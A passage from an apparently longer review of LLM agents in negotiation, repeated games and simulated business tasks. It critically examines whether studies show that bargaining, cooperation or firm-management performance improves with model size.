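The buyer's share comes from self-play, so it does not measure skill. The surplus created rises slightly but steadily with model size, but after accounting for delay, it peaks in the middle of the size range. By that measure, Max does no better than 14B, because it takes longer than 32B to reach agreement and loses the value it added.

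The fall in loss-making deals is more convincing, because the prompt told every model to refuse them. But only the first two models have published sizes, and Alibaba trained them differently. The counts are also small, at about 13 deals for the 14B model and 4 for the 32B model.

When Liang and Xu removed the written messages and allowed only numerical offers, Max's lead over the 32B model in surplus created grew from 2.6 to 12.2 percentage points. The 32B model's surplus fell from 96.1 to 85.7 percent, while Max's fell only from 98.7 to 97.9 percent. The gap may have widened because the 32B model relied more on messages to coordinate.

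Across all nine models, 19.2 percent of deals in the lowest tier lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none among the flagships. Model generation and reasoning could explain much of this apparent capability effect, because the lowest tier contains older models, two of which have no reasoning mode. Those two had rates of 36.2 and 20.0 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the tier, can reason and had a rate of 2.9 percent.

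Misread contracts are an unlikely explanation. A model extracted the final terms from each conversation, and Liang and Xu had a second model from another developer repeat the work on 300 negotiations. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal and disagreed on only one payment.

### Opus and Haiku in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested two model tiers with real people's belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell, and used each person's answers to write instructions for an agent. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without human help.

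Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Random assignment is a major strength because neither a person's possessions nor their bargaining instructions could influence which model they received. Participants exchanged goods based only on one of the all-Opus runs, so no deal involving Haiku was binding.

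For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are statistically significant and large relative to the average price of $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Buyers and sellers gained almost equally from using Opus, unlike in the retail negotiations, perhaps because used goods had no posted retail price for a seller to defend.

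These price estimates include only completed sales. Anthropic acknowledges that they could overstate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus was better at finding promising trades. In the most striking example, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it for $38, a gap much larger than the average effect.

People did not clearly notice the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A statistically significant result would have required at least 20 of the 28 to prefer the same model, so some participants may still have noticed a modest advantage.

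Some participants asked for aggressive bargaining, but this had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Participants chose these instructions themselves, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, which were assigned at random.

*Project Deal* shows that Opus 4.5 negotiated better terms than Haiku 4.5 in its market. It cannot show that parameter count was the reason, because Opus and Haiku are capability tiers whose sizes are undisclosed. A comparison of two models also cannot show whether the gain is gradual, levels off or appears suddenly.

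### What deal rates hide

Most recent models close nearly every deal that could benefit both sides, so the deal rate no longer separates them. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each play the same 1,800 TERMS-Bench games, described earlier, against the benchmark's simulated opponent.

| Model | Deal rate | Surplus share, all feasible games |
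|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.660 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 0.640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |

Doubao had the highest deal rate and the second-lowest surplus share of the 13 models. Gemma, an open model with 31B parameters, ranked fourth overall and beat several flagships, while Opus 4.6 beat its successor, so a newer or higher-tier model is not always a better bargainer. These models come from many developers, so their ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size within a family.

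The ranking of the 11 models changed little when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with ones based on Amazon products (rank correlation 0.90). But stronger models tended to gain from the change and weaker ones to lose, so the gap between them depended on the price range.

The benchmark also helps to explain why weaker models earn less. The researchers compared each model with a near-optimal policy computed for the simulated opponent, then told the models the opponent's true limit, urgency and attitude. This information closed the whole gap for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 2 percent of it for GPT-4o-mini, which could not use the information effectively.

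Even strong models do not reliably benefit from understanding the other side. Giving Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate of the opponent's type, instead of the true type, closed only 1 percent of its gap. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* finds that models can usually work out what the other side wants but do not use that knowledge to plan a sequence of offers. In its experiments, opening offers and short-term accommodation influenced the outcome more.

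### Capability ratings are not parameter counts

The Princeton senior thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) measures capability by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Despite the thesis's title, a trend against Elo is therefore a trend in general capability, not in model size.

The thesis covers three games, in which models divide items, negotiate a diplomatic accord or decide which public projects to fund. Models with higher ratings generally earned more. The thesis also compares each player's payoff with a standard of fairness, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Signs that stronger models took more than a fair share were clearest in the item-division and diplomatic games. In the public-projects game, the models' main difficulty was coordinating when money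 was scarce.

A conference version by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, also titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, extends the work to more than 30 models and 5,000 games. Higher-rated models increased the total gain and also took more from weaker opponents. This matters to buyers of these systems because upgrading one side may leave the other worse off even when the total grows. A larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve bargaining results.

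### Which findings hold up

The table compares the five studies with the most detailed designs.

| Study | Models | Prompts | Interface | Elicitation | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Six sizes, one family | One per role | Free text, read by GPT-4o | Same untuned setup | Discount from retail |
| Oh and colleagues | Mostly tiers; two known sizes | Three methods | Set list of actions | Methods compared at each size | Price, product and closing |
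| Liang and Xu | Mostly tiers; two known sizes | Common prompt, with variations | Messages and formal offers | Reasoning effort varied for one model | Surplus created and its division |
| Anthropic | Two tiers | Personal instructions | Free text on Slack | No tuning for each tier | Price and number of deals |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixed families | Common prompt | JSON, with violations logged | Highest reasoning setting | Surplus over feasible games |

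The Qwen2.5 result is still evidence that performance improves with size within one model family, under one prompt. The gain is probably real, because it appeared in both roles and against two sets of opponents. Its magnitude is uncertain, because some of it may come from small models ignoring price limits or from GPT-4o misreading their messages. Qwen2.5 also did better at 72B than at 7B in the freight tournament, which used a different game, so the gain is less likely to be a quirk of the retail task.

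There is also good evidence that a developer's higher-tier model can get better terms than a lower-tier one from the same opponents. GPT-5.2 did so against GPT-5 models, and Opus 4.5 in a randomised market. Among AgoraBench's three GPT models, however, the higher tier did not do better for every pair of tiers or on every score.

The evidence does not support a general figure for how much surplus a model gains with each doubling in size. It also does not support ranking models from different developers by parameter count or treating a buyer's share in self-play as a measure of skill.

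None of the five studies carefully tuned a separate setup for each model in a long series of model sizes. This could matter because the planning scaffold in PieArena changed the gaps between models. The most useful next experiment would rerun the six Qwen2.5 models with about ten prompt versions and test every pairing in both roles. It would count price-limit breaches separately and give a score of zero when the agents failed to reach a feasible deal.

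## Repeated games and public goods

In bargaining, a larger share of the surplus means the model did better for its owner. Studies of repeated games often report how much a model cooperates, or how closely its choices match those of people. Neither measures skill directly, so a trend with model size is harder to interpret than in bargaining.

### Four games and their payoffs

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect, usually for ten rounds. In the standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing.

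In the public-goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens and the group as a whole gains 0.6. Everyone ends the round with 32 tokens if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives, but a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 44.

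In *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Both received what they requested, and a player who requested exactly one shekel less than the other got an extra 20 shekels.

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, everyone picks zero. In early experiments, people's first guesses averaged about 37.

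Researchers use the last two games to estimate how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as requesting 20 shekels or guessing 50. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0 (19 shekels, or a guess of about 33), a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Arad and Rubinstein found that almost all their subjects used at most three levels, which corresponds to requests of 17 shekels or more.

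### Cooperating more is not the same as playing better

The best cooperation rate depends on the opponent. The table shows a player's total over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Opponent | Player always cooperates | Player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat: cooperates first, then copies the player's last move | 30 | 14 |

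The best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 points. A model may cooperate in every round because it predicts that its partner will reciprocate or because it fails to account for the possible gain from defecting, and the cooperation rate is the same in both cases.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more with a fixed partner (56.1 percent of rounds) than when partners changed (28.5 percent). A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions.

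*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reduces the ambiguity with a task in which agents lose nothing by helping and the instructions ask them to cooperate. Some of the more capable models still cooperated less. An explicit protocol helped models that struggled to carry out the task, while models that understood it but withheld help responded to a tiny reward for helping. Evaluators can try a protocol and a small reward to find out why a model cooperates little.

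### Twelve open models and human reference values

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares twelve open models with published results from human experiments. The test suite, SILICA, includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game, the 11–20 game, several one-shot bargaining games and a game about agreeing on a name. Bin Tareaf ran it 9,115 times, with copies of a single model playing one another in each run. Bin Tareaf published the analysis plan, including how close a result had to be to count as a match, on 15 August 2026, about three hours before the first run.

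The models resembled people mostly at the start of a game. In the first round of the public-goods game, people give about half their tokens, and eight of the eleven models with enough data came within 10 percentage points of that. By round ten, people give only about 15 percent, and no model matched that. Seven of the eleven gave more at the end than at the start. Nothing in the game prevented a decline, since contributions from a simple program that imitates how people respond to others' contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent.

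In the prisoner's dilemma, average human cooperation rates range from 20 to 50 percent across studies. None of the twelve models had an average rate within that range.

Qwen3-14B, one of the eight models that matched in the first round, gave an average of exactly half in every run and still gave half in the last round.

### Four sizes of Qwen3

The Qwen3 models form the longest series of model sizes in the study. Contributions are shares of the tokens each player received. The last row shows how far a model's requests were from people's, as a fraction of the nine-shekel range.

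| | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| First-round contribution | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Final-round contribution | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Distance from human choices, 11–20 game | 0.637 | 0.576 | 0.218 | 0.062 |

Only the distance in the 11–20 game improves with every increase in model size. Cooperation rises sharply between 4B and 8B but shows no clear trend after that. Final contributions fall from far above the human level to below it.

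Whether that fall is an improvement depends on the score. In the final round, four copies of the 4B model earn 32 tokens each and four copies of the 32B model earn 20. But an individual player always does better by keeping everything, so a score based on individual best replies would favour the 32B model.

Neither trend held in the Qwen2.5 family. Between 7B and 14B, final contributions rose from 0.48 to 0.79, and the distance from human play in the 11–20 game grew from 0.166 to 0.224.

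Differences between model generations were as large as any size effect. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in 100 percent. An evaluator would report that cooperation rises steeply with size if they compared Qwen3-14B with Qwen1.5-7B, but that it falls if they compared it with Qwen2.5-7B.

The comparison across Qwen3 sizes also has confounds. Alibaba trained the 32B chat model differently from the smaller ones, and Bin Tareaf quantized four of the twelve models. The 32B model was probably one of the four, since at 16 bits it would not fit on the study's consumer graphics card.

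### What a trend in strategic depth can show

Bin Tareaf describes the falling distance in the 11–20 game as an improvement in strategic depth, but the distance measures how closely a model's requests resemble people's. The small models' requests were far from people's and, unexpectedly, lower. The 8B model's distance of 0.576 is about 5.2 shekels. Since people mostly request 17 or more, it must typically have requested about 12.

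On the usual scale, a request of 12 corresponds to eight levels of reasoning, far more than people use. The model more likely chose a low number for some other reason. The choice also paid badly, because two players who both request 12 get 12 each, whereas a request of 20 guarantees 20.

Even a request in the human range gives little evidence of how the model reached it. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) shows why with a level-0 player who picks at random. Level 1 then requests 19, level 2 requests 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Level 10 goes back to 20 and level 11 to 19, so the paper concludes that a request of 19 could come from a level-1 or a level-11 player.

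*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) prefers the 11–20 game to the beauty contest because its rules are simpler and models are less likely to have memorised the results. These are good reasons to use it, but the Qwen3 trend is still ambiguous. It shows only that the larger models chose more like people in one game under one prompt. To show better strategic reasoning, an evaluator would have to change the payoffs, or what the model knows about its opponent, and check that the model's choice changes correctly.

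Bin Tareaf used a standard and an altered version of the ultimatum game. Responders received fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. A responder who refused got nothing in the standard version but 40 points in the altered one, and so should have refused every offer below 40 in the altered version.

When refusing paid 40 points, only one model reliably refused lower offers. DeepSeek's 7B R1-Distill, the only reasoning-trained model in the study, refused offers of up to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen3-14B raised the lowest offer it accepted from 25 to 33. Qwen3-32B accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points.

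The larger Qwen3 models responded better than the 8B model, but 32B did no better than 14B. In Qwen2.5, the 7B model moved its threshold in the right direction, and the 14B model lowered its threshold from 33 to 10. Reasoning training may matter more than size here, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single model, and Bin Tareaf had switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models.

### Changes to the setup

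Bin Tareaf also tested changes that did not alter the payoffs. Some affected only the presentation, such as showing the history as prose instead of a table. Others affected the content, such as giving the agents a selfish persona or asking them to reason step by step. Presentation changes made a statistically significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons (11 percent), and content changes did so in 56 of 111 (50 percent).

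Presentation mattered less often, but its effects could be very large. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85 to 27 percent. The lower rate is within the human range, so an evaluator who used the swapped order would have reported that Qwen3-14B cooperates about as much as people do.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, to about the level the 4B model showed in the original setup. The large difference in cooperation between the two models therefore depends on how the evaluator asks for an answer.

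The length of the history in the prompt can matter just as much. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1 percent of the time when its prompt included one past round and 25.3 percent when it included 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 percent of the time in both cases. The gap between the two models was therefore about 1 percentage point with one round of history and about 75 points with 80 rounds.

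A test of how agents agree on a name shows that the harness can also lead researchers to a wrong explanation. Twenty-four agents met in random pairs, and each proposed one of ten names. Six models settled on a shared name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. In the five cases with saved logs, all of the first 20 pairs had matched on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were repeating a result from their training text rather than negotiating.

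But all the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the harness had replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The same five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. The models did negotiate once they could no longer rely on a shared order, although they still favoured particular names.

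This game could not have revealed a size effect within Qwen3, because all four sizes agreed on a name in every run.

### Six sizes of Qwen2.5

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a longer series of model sizes, with six Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B parameters. For the public-goods game, Teo combined the six sizes with five temperatures (which control how randomly the model chooses tokens), two quantization levels, base and instruct versions, and three descriptions of the game, for 360 combinations.

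In the beauty contest, guesses fell steadily with model size at three of the five temperatures, but only when the 3B and 32B models were excluded. The four remaining models would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, which gives the p-value of 0.042 that Teo reports. This p-value overstates the evidence, because Teo appears to have used the same results to choose which models to exclude.

The 3B model's average guess was 0.91 at four bits, 44.51 at eight bits and 39.16 at sixteen. Since perfect reasoning leads to a guess of zero, an evaluator with only the four-bit results could have concluded that the 3B model reasoned most deeply in its family. Teo attributes the low four-bit guess to quantization. Quantization had no significant average effect across the public-goods games, so an average over all model sizes can hide a serious problem at one size.

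The 32B model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. If we count down from 50, this is less than one level of reasoning. But 44.44 is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from 100 instead, and we cannot determine which from the guess alone.

Size had a clearer effect in the public-goods game when Teo told each model how much the others would give. At a temperature of 0.7, the 1.5B model gave 0.18 tokens more for each extra token the others would give, the 7B model 0.27 more and the 32B model 0.57 more. People typically give 0.5 to 0.7 more. The models ranked in the same order at every temperature. The difference between the two smaller models could be due to chance, but the 32B model was clearly more responsive than the 1.5B model.

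Despite this responsiveness, average contributions rose over ten rounds at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round, whereas people's contributions fell by 0.91. The few combinations in which contributions declined all used the 3B model with a competitive description of the game. The 32B model kept giving its usual amount at four of the five temperatures even when the prompt announced the final round.

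Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and do not update it as play continues. The results fit this account, but choices alone cannot confirm what happens inside a model. This account may also apply only to Qwen2.5, since Qwen3-32B's contributions fell from 15 percent to zero in Bin Tareaf's study.

The two studies can also be compared directly, because both ran Qwen2.5 7B and 14B with the same returns and the same number of players, tokens and rounds. The table shows average contributions in the final round. Teo's figures are for instruct models with a neutral description of the game.

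| Study | 7B | 14B | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf | 48% | 79% | +31 points |
| Teo | 78% | 62% | −16 points |

The two measured effects of size differ by 47 points and are in opposite directions. The prompts, temperatures and amount of history differed, and precision may have too, so we cannot tell which of these caused the disagreement. The disagreement is a strong reason not to treat either result as the effect of size on cooperation in Qwen2.5.

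### Cooperation across developers and generations

Commercial models vary just as much. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the ten games about cooperation, rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Newer models moved in opposite directions at two developers. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o to 38.5 with GPT-4.1 and 6.3 with GPT-5. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 with 2.5 and 56.8 with 3. A newer or generally more capable model is therefore not reliably more or less cooperative. (Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would find that the new model defects 33 times as often. By these figures, it would defect about twice as often.)

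Affonso suggests that cooperation increases with model capacity within a generation, partly because Anthropic's top models cooperated about 70 percent of the time and its smaller Haiku 4.5 about 40 percent. But the top models played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination, while Haiku also played other language models.

After the first round, Opus 4.6 cooperated 68 percent of the time and Haiku about 37 percent. Differences in their opponents' behaviour could explain about 14 points of this 31-point gap. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time when its opponent had just cooperated and 5.1 percent when its opponent had just defected. Opus's opponents had just cooperated in 72 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for Haiku's. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, Haiku's cooperation rate would have risen to about 51 percent. However,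 some of Opus's opponents may have cooperated more because Opus did.

Average rates also don't show how cooperation changes at the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. Defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma always earns more, because the opponent can no longer respond. Opus may have given up points out of a preference for cooperation or because it did not reason about the end of the game, and Affonso's design cannot separate these explanations.

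Affonso also concludes that strategic depth has converged across developers, with scores from 0.54 to 0.90. These scores cannot be compared with SILICA's, because one of the five games Affonso uses is an "11–20" game with different rules. In Affonso's version, only the lower request pays out if the two add up to more than 20. Any two requests of at least 11 add up to more than 20, so players should undercut each other down to 11, but Affonso gives the equilibrium as 15.

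The differences in cooperation can disappear when players meet only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, large and small, with and without reasoning, in four one-shot dilemmas, and all of them defected throughout. Contracts that let players pay each other for cooperating, and mediators that could choose on players' behalf, restored cooperation most effectively.

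### Strong reasoning and human-like negotiation

Developers mostly train reasoning modes to find better answers, but researchers who use models in place of people need realistic behaviour. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, tested whether reasoning makes models' behaviour more realistic. Five agents negotiated over a regulation for 15 turns, and an authority decided any issues they left unresolved. The study varied reasoning and memory within each model. It did not vary parameter count or measure how well the models negotiated for their own side.

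Without structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations failed to reach agreement. With reasoning turned on, all 135 runs across three model families also failed. For comparison, real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time.

Reasoning made some of the failures look more realistic. In a scenario about electricity cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning on softened their positions in 93 percent of runs, and no two runs followed the same path, but all 15 ended without agreement. A researcher who checked only for variety and concessions would have missed the failure to agree. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on was much more rigid, making a counteroffer on every turn of every run.

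Refusing to settle could have been a sensible strategy, since the agents faced no penalty for leaving the decision to the authority. But simple programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, so agreement was possible under the rules.

Agreement became common when each agent kept short private notes on concessions, open issues and the other side. With these notes, 141 of 180 negotiations ended in agreement, including at least 13 of 15 in every scenario for the Gemini and DeepSeek models. Neither free-form private thinking nor a ready-made summary of who had softened their position and how many turns remained helped. But the notes made the outcomes less human-like in a different way, because 42 of the Gemini model's 45 runs with notes ended in a compromise.

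## Markets, firms and survival on a budget

When a model runs a simulated firm, its profit depends partly on trading rules, market conditions and running costs that the evaluator sets. Each of these can change how much a larger model seems to gain, even though profit or bankruptcy seems easier to interpret than a cooperation rate. In one study, a 9B model kept a company solvent four times as often as a 397B model of the same generation.

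### A lending company over eleven years

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts eleven models in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender. The lender starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. A run lasts up to 132 months, but it ends with a score of zero as soon as the lender's cash falls below zero.

Each month, the model chooses one action: closing the books (which produces accurate accounts), asking for outside money, or passing. Before choosing, it can make up to 20 tool calls to check the cash balance, retrieve company records, look up past economic data and forecast cash flow from its own assumptions. The harness clears the conversation every month, so the model has to save notes for itself.

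A model has to ask for money well before it runs out. A successful request brings in 70 to 100 percent of the amount requested, but only after one to six months. Selling shares gets harder with every successful round, while loans are easier to get but add interest payments. If the company survives to the end,

score = 5 × revenue over the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

The table shows results for two finance professionals and five of the models. Each of the three columns after the score gives the share of months in which the player took that action.

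| | Runs survived | Average score | Passed | Closed the books | Asked for money | Tool calls per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | $152.2M | 2.3% | 94.3% | 3.4% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8M | 58.4% | 28.1% | 13.5% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $16.0M | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | $16.1M | 60.9% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | $0 | 92.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 4.6 |
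| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $0 | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.8 |

The 9B model's average score was 4.9 times that of the 397B model, and Han and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably perform better.

### Why the 9B model may have survived

The ratio of 4.9 rests on very few runs. Each of the two models played five times, and the 9B model survived four times and the 397B model once. If both had the same chance of survival, luck alone would split the five survivals at least this unevenly about one time in five. In the runs that survived, the average scores were much closer, at about $98.5 million and $80 million. (Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported survival rate of 50 percent cannot come from five runs, and its published averages and spreads fit two.)

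All the runs also share one economic history, although chance affects the company's internal figures and the outcome of its requests for money. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. Even a hundred runs per model would therefore show only how the models handle this particular downturn.

The 9B model passed less often than any other model, so lucky inaction does not explain the result. GPT-5.4 passed almost every month and never survived. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, it identified at the start that lending was draining the company's cash, but it reversed that assessment after a reassuring forecast and gradually stopped checking. In month 58 it described the company's cash as a healthy $6.3 million, but that was the previous month's figure, and the company had about $550,000 left.

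A better explanation is that the 9B model asked for money more often. Its averages imply about 16 requests per run, compared with about four for the 397B model. Only 24 percent of its requests succeeded, while 60 percent of the larger model's did, but it raised $92 million per run and the larger model raised $26 million.

The rules favour this behaviour. In the published formulas, a failed request only uses up that month's action, and a large request is as likely to succeed as a small one. The score counts the money raised as cash but subtracts nothing for new shares or unpaid loans. Cash made up 90 percent of the human experts' final score. GPT-5.4, by contrast, repeatedly gave dilution of existing shareholders as a reason not to raise money. A real finance chief would also consider dilution, although it does not affect the score here.

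A simple program that asked for a large sum every few months might therefore do well, but Han and colleagues did not test one. Without that baseline, we cannot tell whether the 9B model planned for the downturn or had a habit that happened to suit the rules. Asking often was not enough, since Llama 3 8B asked in an even larger share of months and survived only once. It raised just $27 million per run, apparently because it asked for much smaller amounts.

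At 3.9 calls a month, the penalty for tool use is about $2.6 million over a full run, too little to explain the gap in scores directly. The 397B model's problem was how it used the information. It did not close the books in any run. In the run described in detail, it kept forecasting from its own optimistic assumptions and asked for money only when $261,000 remained, too late for the funds to arrive.

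Reasoning settings could also matter, but the study does not report them. Hakimov and colleagues found that a reasoning version of one Qwen3 model scored 56 points higher than the ordinary version in negotiation games, so a difference in this setting could outweigh any effect of size. Anyone repeating the comparison should run both Qwen models with reasoning on and off, under several economic histories, alongside the simple program.

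The human result shows that survival is possible under these rules, but it may exaggerate the gap between people and models. Two experts with the same years of experience as the two players had checked the simulator's full trajectories for realism. If these experts were the players, they may have known a downturn was coming. The two players also used very different strategies, since the published averages imply that one borrowed about $150 million and the other borrowed nothing.

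The study is good evidence that a very large model can fail at this task, but weak evidence that smaller models are better at it.

### A year of running a vending machine

Other business simulations also have few runs per model. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' benchmark of the same name, in which an agent operates a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent manages stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The headline score is the average of five runs.

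An average like this combines how much a good run earns with how often runs collapse. The Decoder reported that every model had runs that went wrong in the original version. In a typical case, the agent wrongly believed an order had arrived, then got stuck in a loop or gave up. A larger model may have a higher average because it earns more in ordinary runs or because it collapses less often. Low earnings and frequent collapses have different remedies, so evaluators should publish every run's final balance.

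A chart from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) shows balances on Vending-Bench 2 rising over time, by $799 a month for Western models and $1,047 a month for Chinese ones. The chart doesn't show how balances change with model size, and it includes only profitable models. If an evaluator comparing models of different sizes also left out the unprofitable ones, the smallest models would probably drop out first, and the rest would give a misleading picture of the effect of size.

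### When every token costs energy

Most studies leave out the cost of running the model. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made that cost part of the game. Five agents start with a store of energy and spend some of it on every token they write. An agent that runs out stops playing unless another agent donates energy to it.

In each of 30 rounds, the agents recommend actions to one another, and each then takes on a job, donates energy or does nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions that pay 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. Agents who solve the same job share the reward, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The cost of a model call is

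C = k × T × S^α

where T is the number of tokens written, including reasoning, and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. Hansen and colleagues set k to 0.015 and α to 0.5. A 4B model then pays 30 units for 1,000 tokens and a 9B model pays 45. As a control, they also set α to zero, so that every model paid 15 units for 1,000 tokens.

The table shows averages over five runs in which each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy. Efficiency is energy earned divided by energy spent, so an agent with a value below 1 loses energy.

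| | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger models pay more per token (α = 0.5)** | | | | | |
| Rounds active | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| Energy spent per round | 127 | 104 | 140 | 330 | 451 |
| Efficiency | 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| **Same price per token (α = 0)** | | | | | |
| Rounds active | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
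| Energy spent per round | 66 | 55 | 71 | 115 | 153 |
| Efficiency | 2.67 | 2.13 | 2.76 | 1.74 | 1.51 |

With the size penalty, the two larger models ran out of energy in every run and the three smaller ones never did. Without it, all five survived. The abstract states that the larger models spent more than they gained even without the penalty, but the results show that every agent earned more than it spent. The larger models still spent the most and had the lowest efficiency.

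The larger models are two Qwen models, one from an older generation, while the smaller models come from three developers. The only comparison within one generation is between Qwen3.5 4B and 9B. The formula for energy use implies that the 4B model wrote about 4,700 tokens per round and the 9B model about 10,000. With the penalty, the 9B model used 3.2 times as much energy because it wrote 2.1 times as many tokens and was charged 1.5 times as much energy for each one.

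Although the prompt gave the price per token, none of the models wrote much less when tokens cost more. Each model's tokens per round differed by about 5 percent or less between the two settings. Survival in this game therefore depended largely on how much a model usually wrote and on the price the researchers chose.

The token price can decide which model finishes with more energy. At equal token prices, the 9B model earned roughly 230 units per round and the 4B model 195, but the 9B model's extra tokens cost more than its extra earnings. It would have finished with more energy than the 4B model if 1,000 tokens had cost less than about 6.5 units instead of 15. This estimate is rough because earnings varied greatly between runs. In a cooperative version of the game, where the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, the 9B model earned less than the 4B model even before token costs,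 so no token price would have reversed the result.

The number of model calls per round also affects how long an agent survives. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion phase, the 9B model stayed active for 15.6 rounds on average instead of 5.2. Cooperation also kept it active longer, for 10.4 rounds, partly because smaller agents donated energy to revive it. Gemma spent 29 percent of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of five runs. Survival in the cooperative game is therefore a poor measure of an agent's own ability.

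Evaluators should report earnings, tokens and the assumed price separately, so that readers can apply their own costs. They should also justify their choice of α. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, which corresponds to an α of 1. At that value, the price per token would be 2.25 times as high for the 9B model as for the 4B model. A company buying access to a hosted model should use the provider's prices instead.

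### The same traders under five sets of rules

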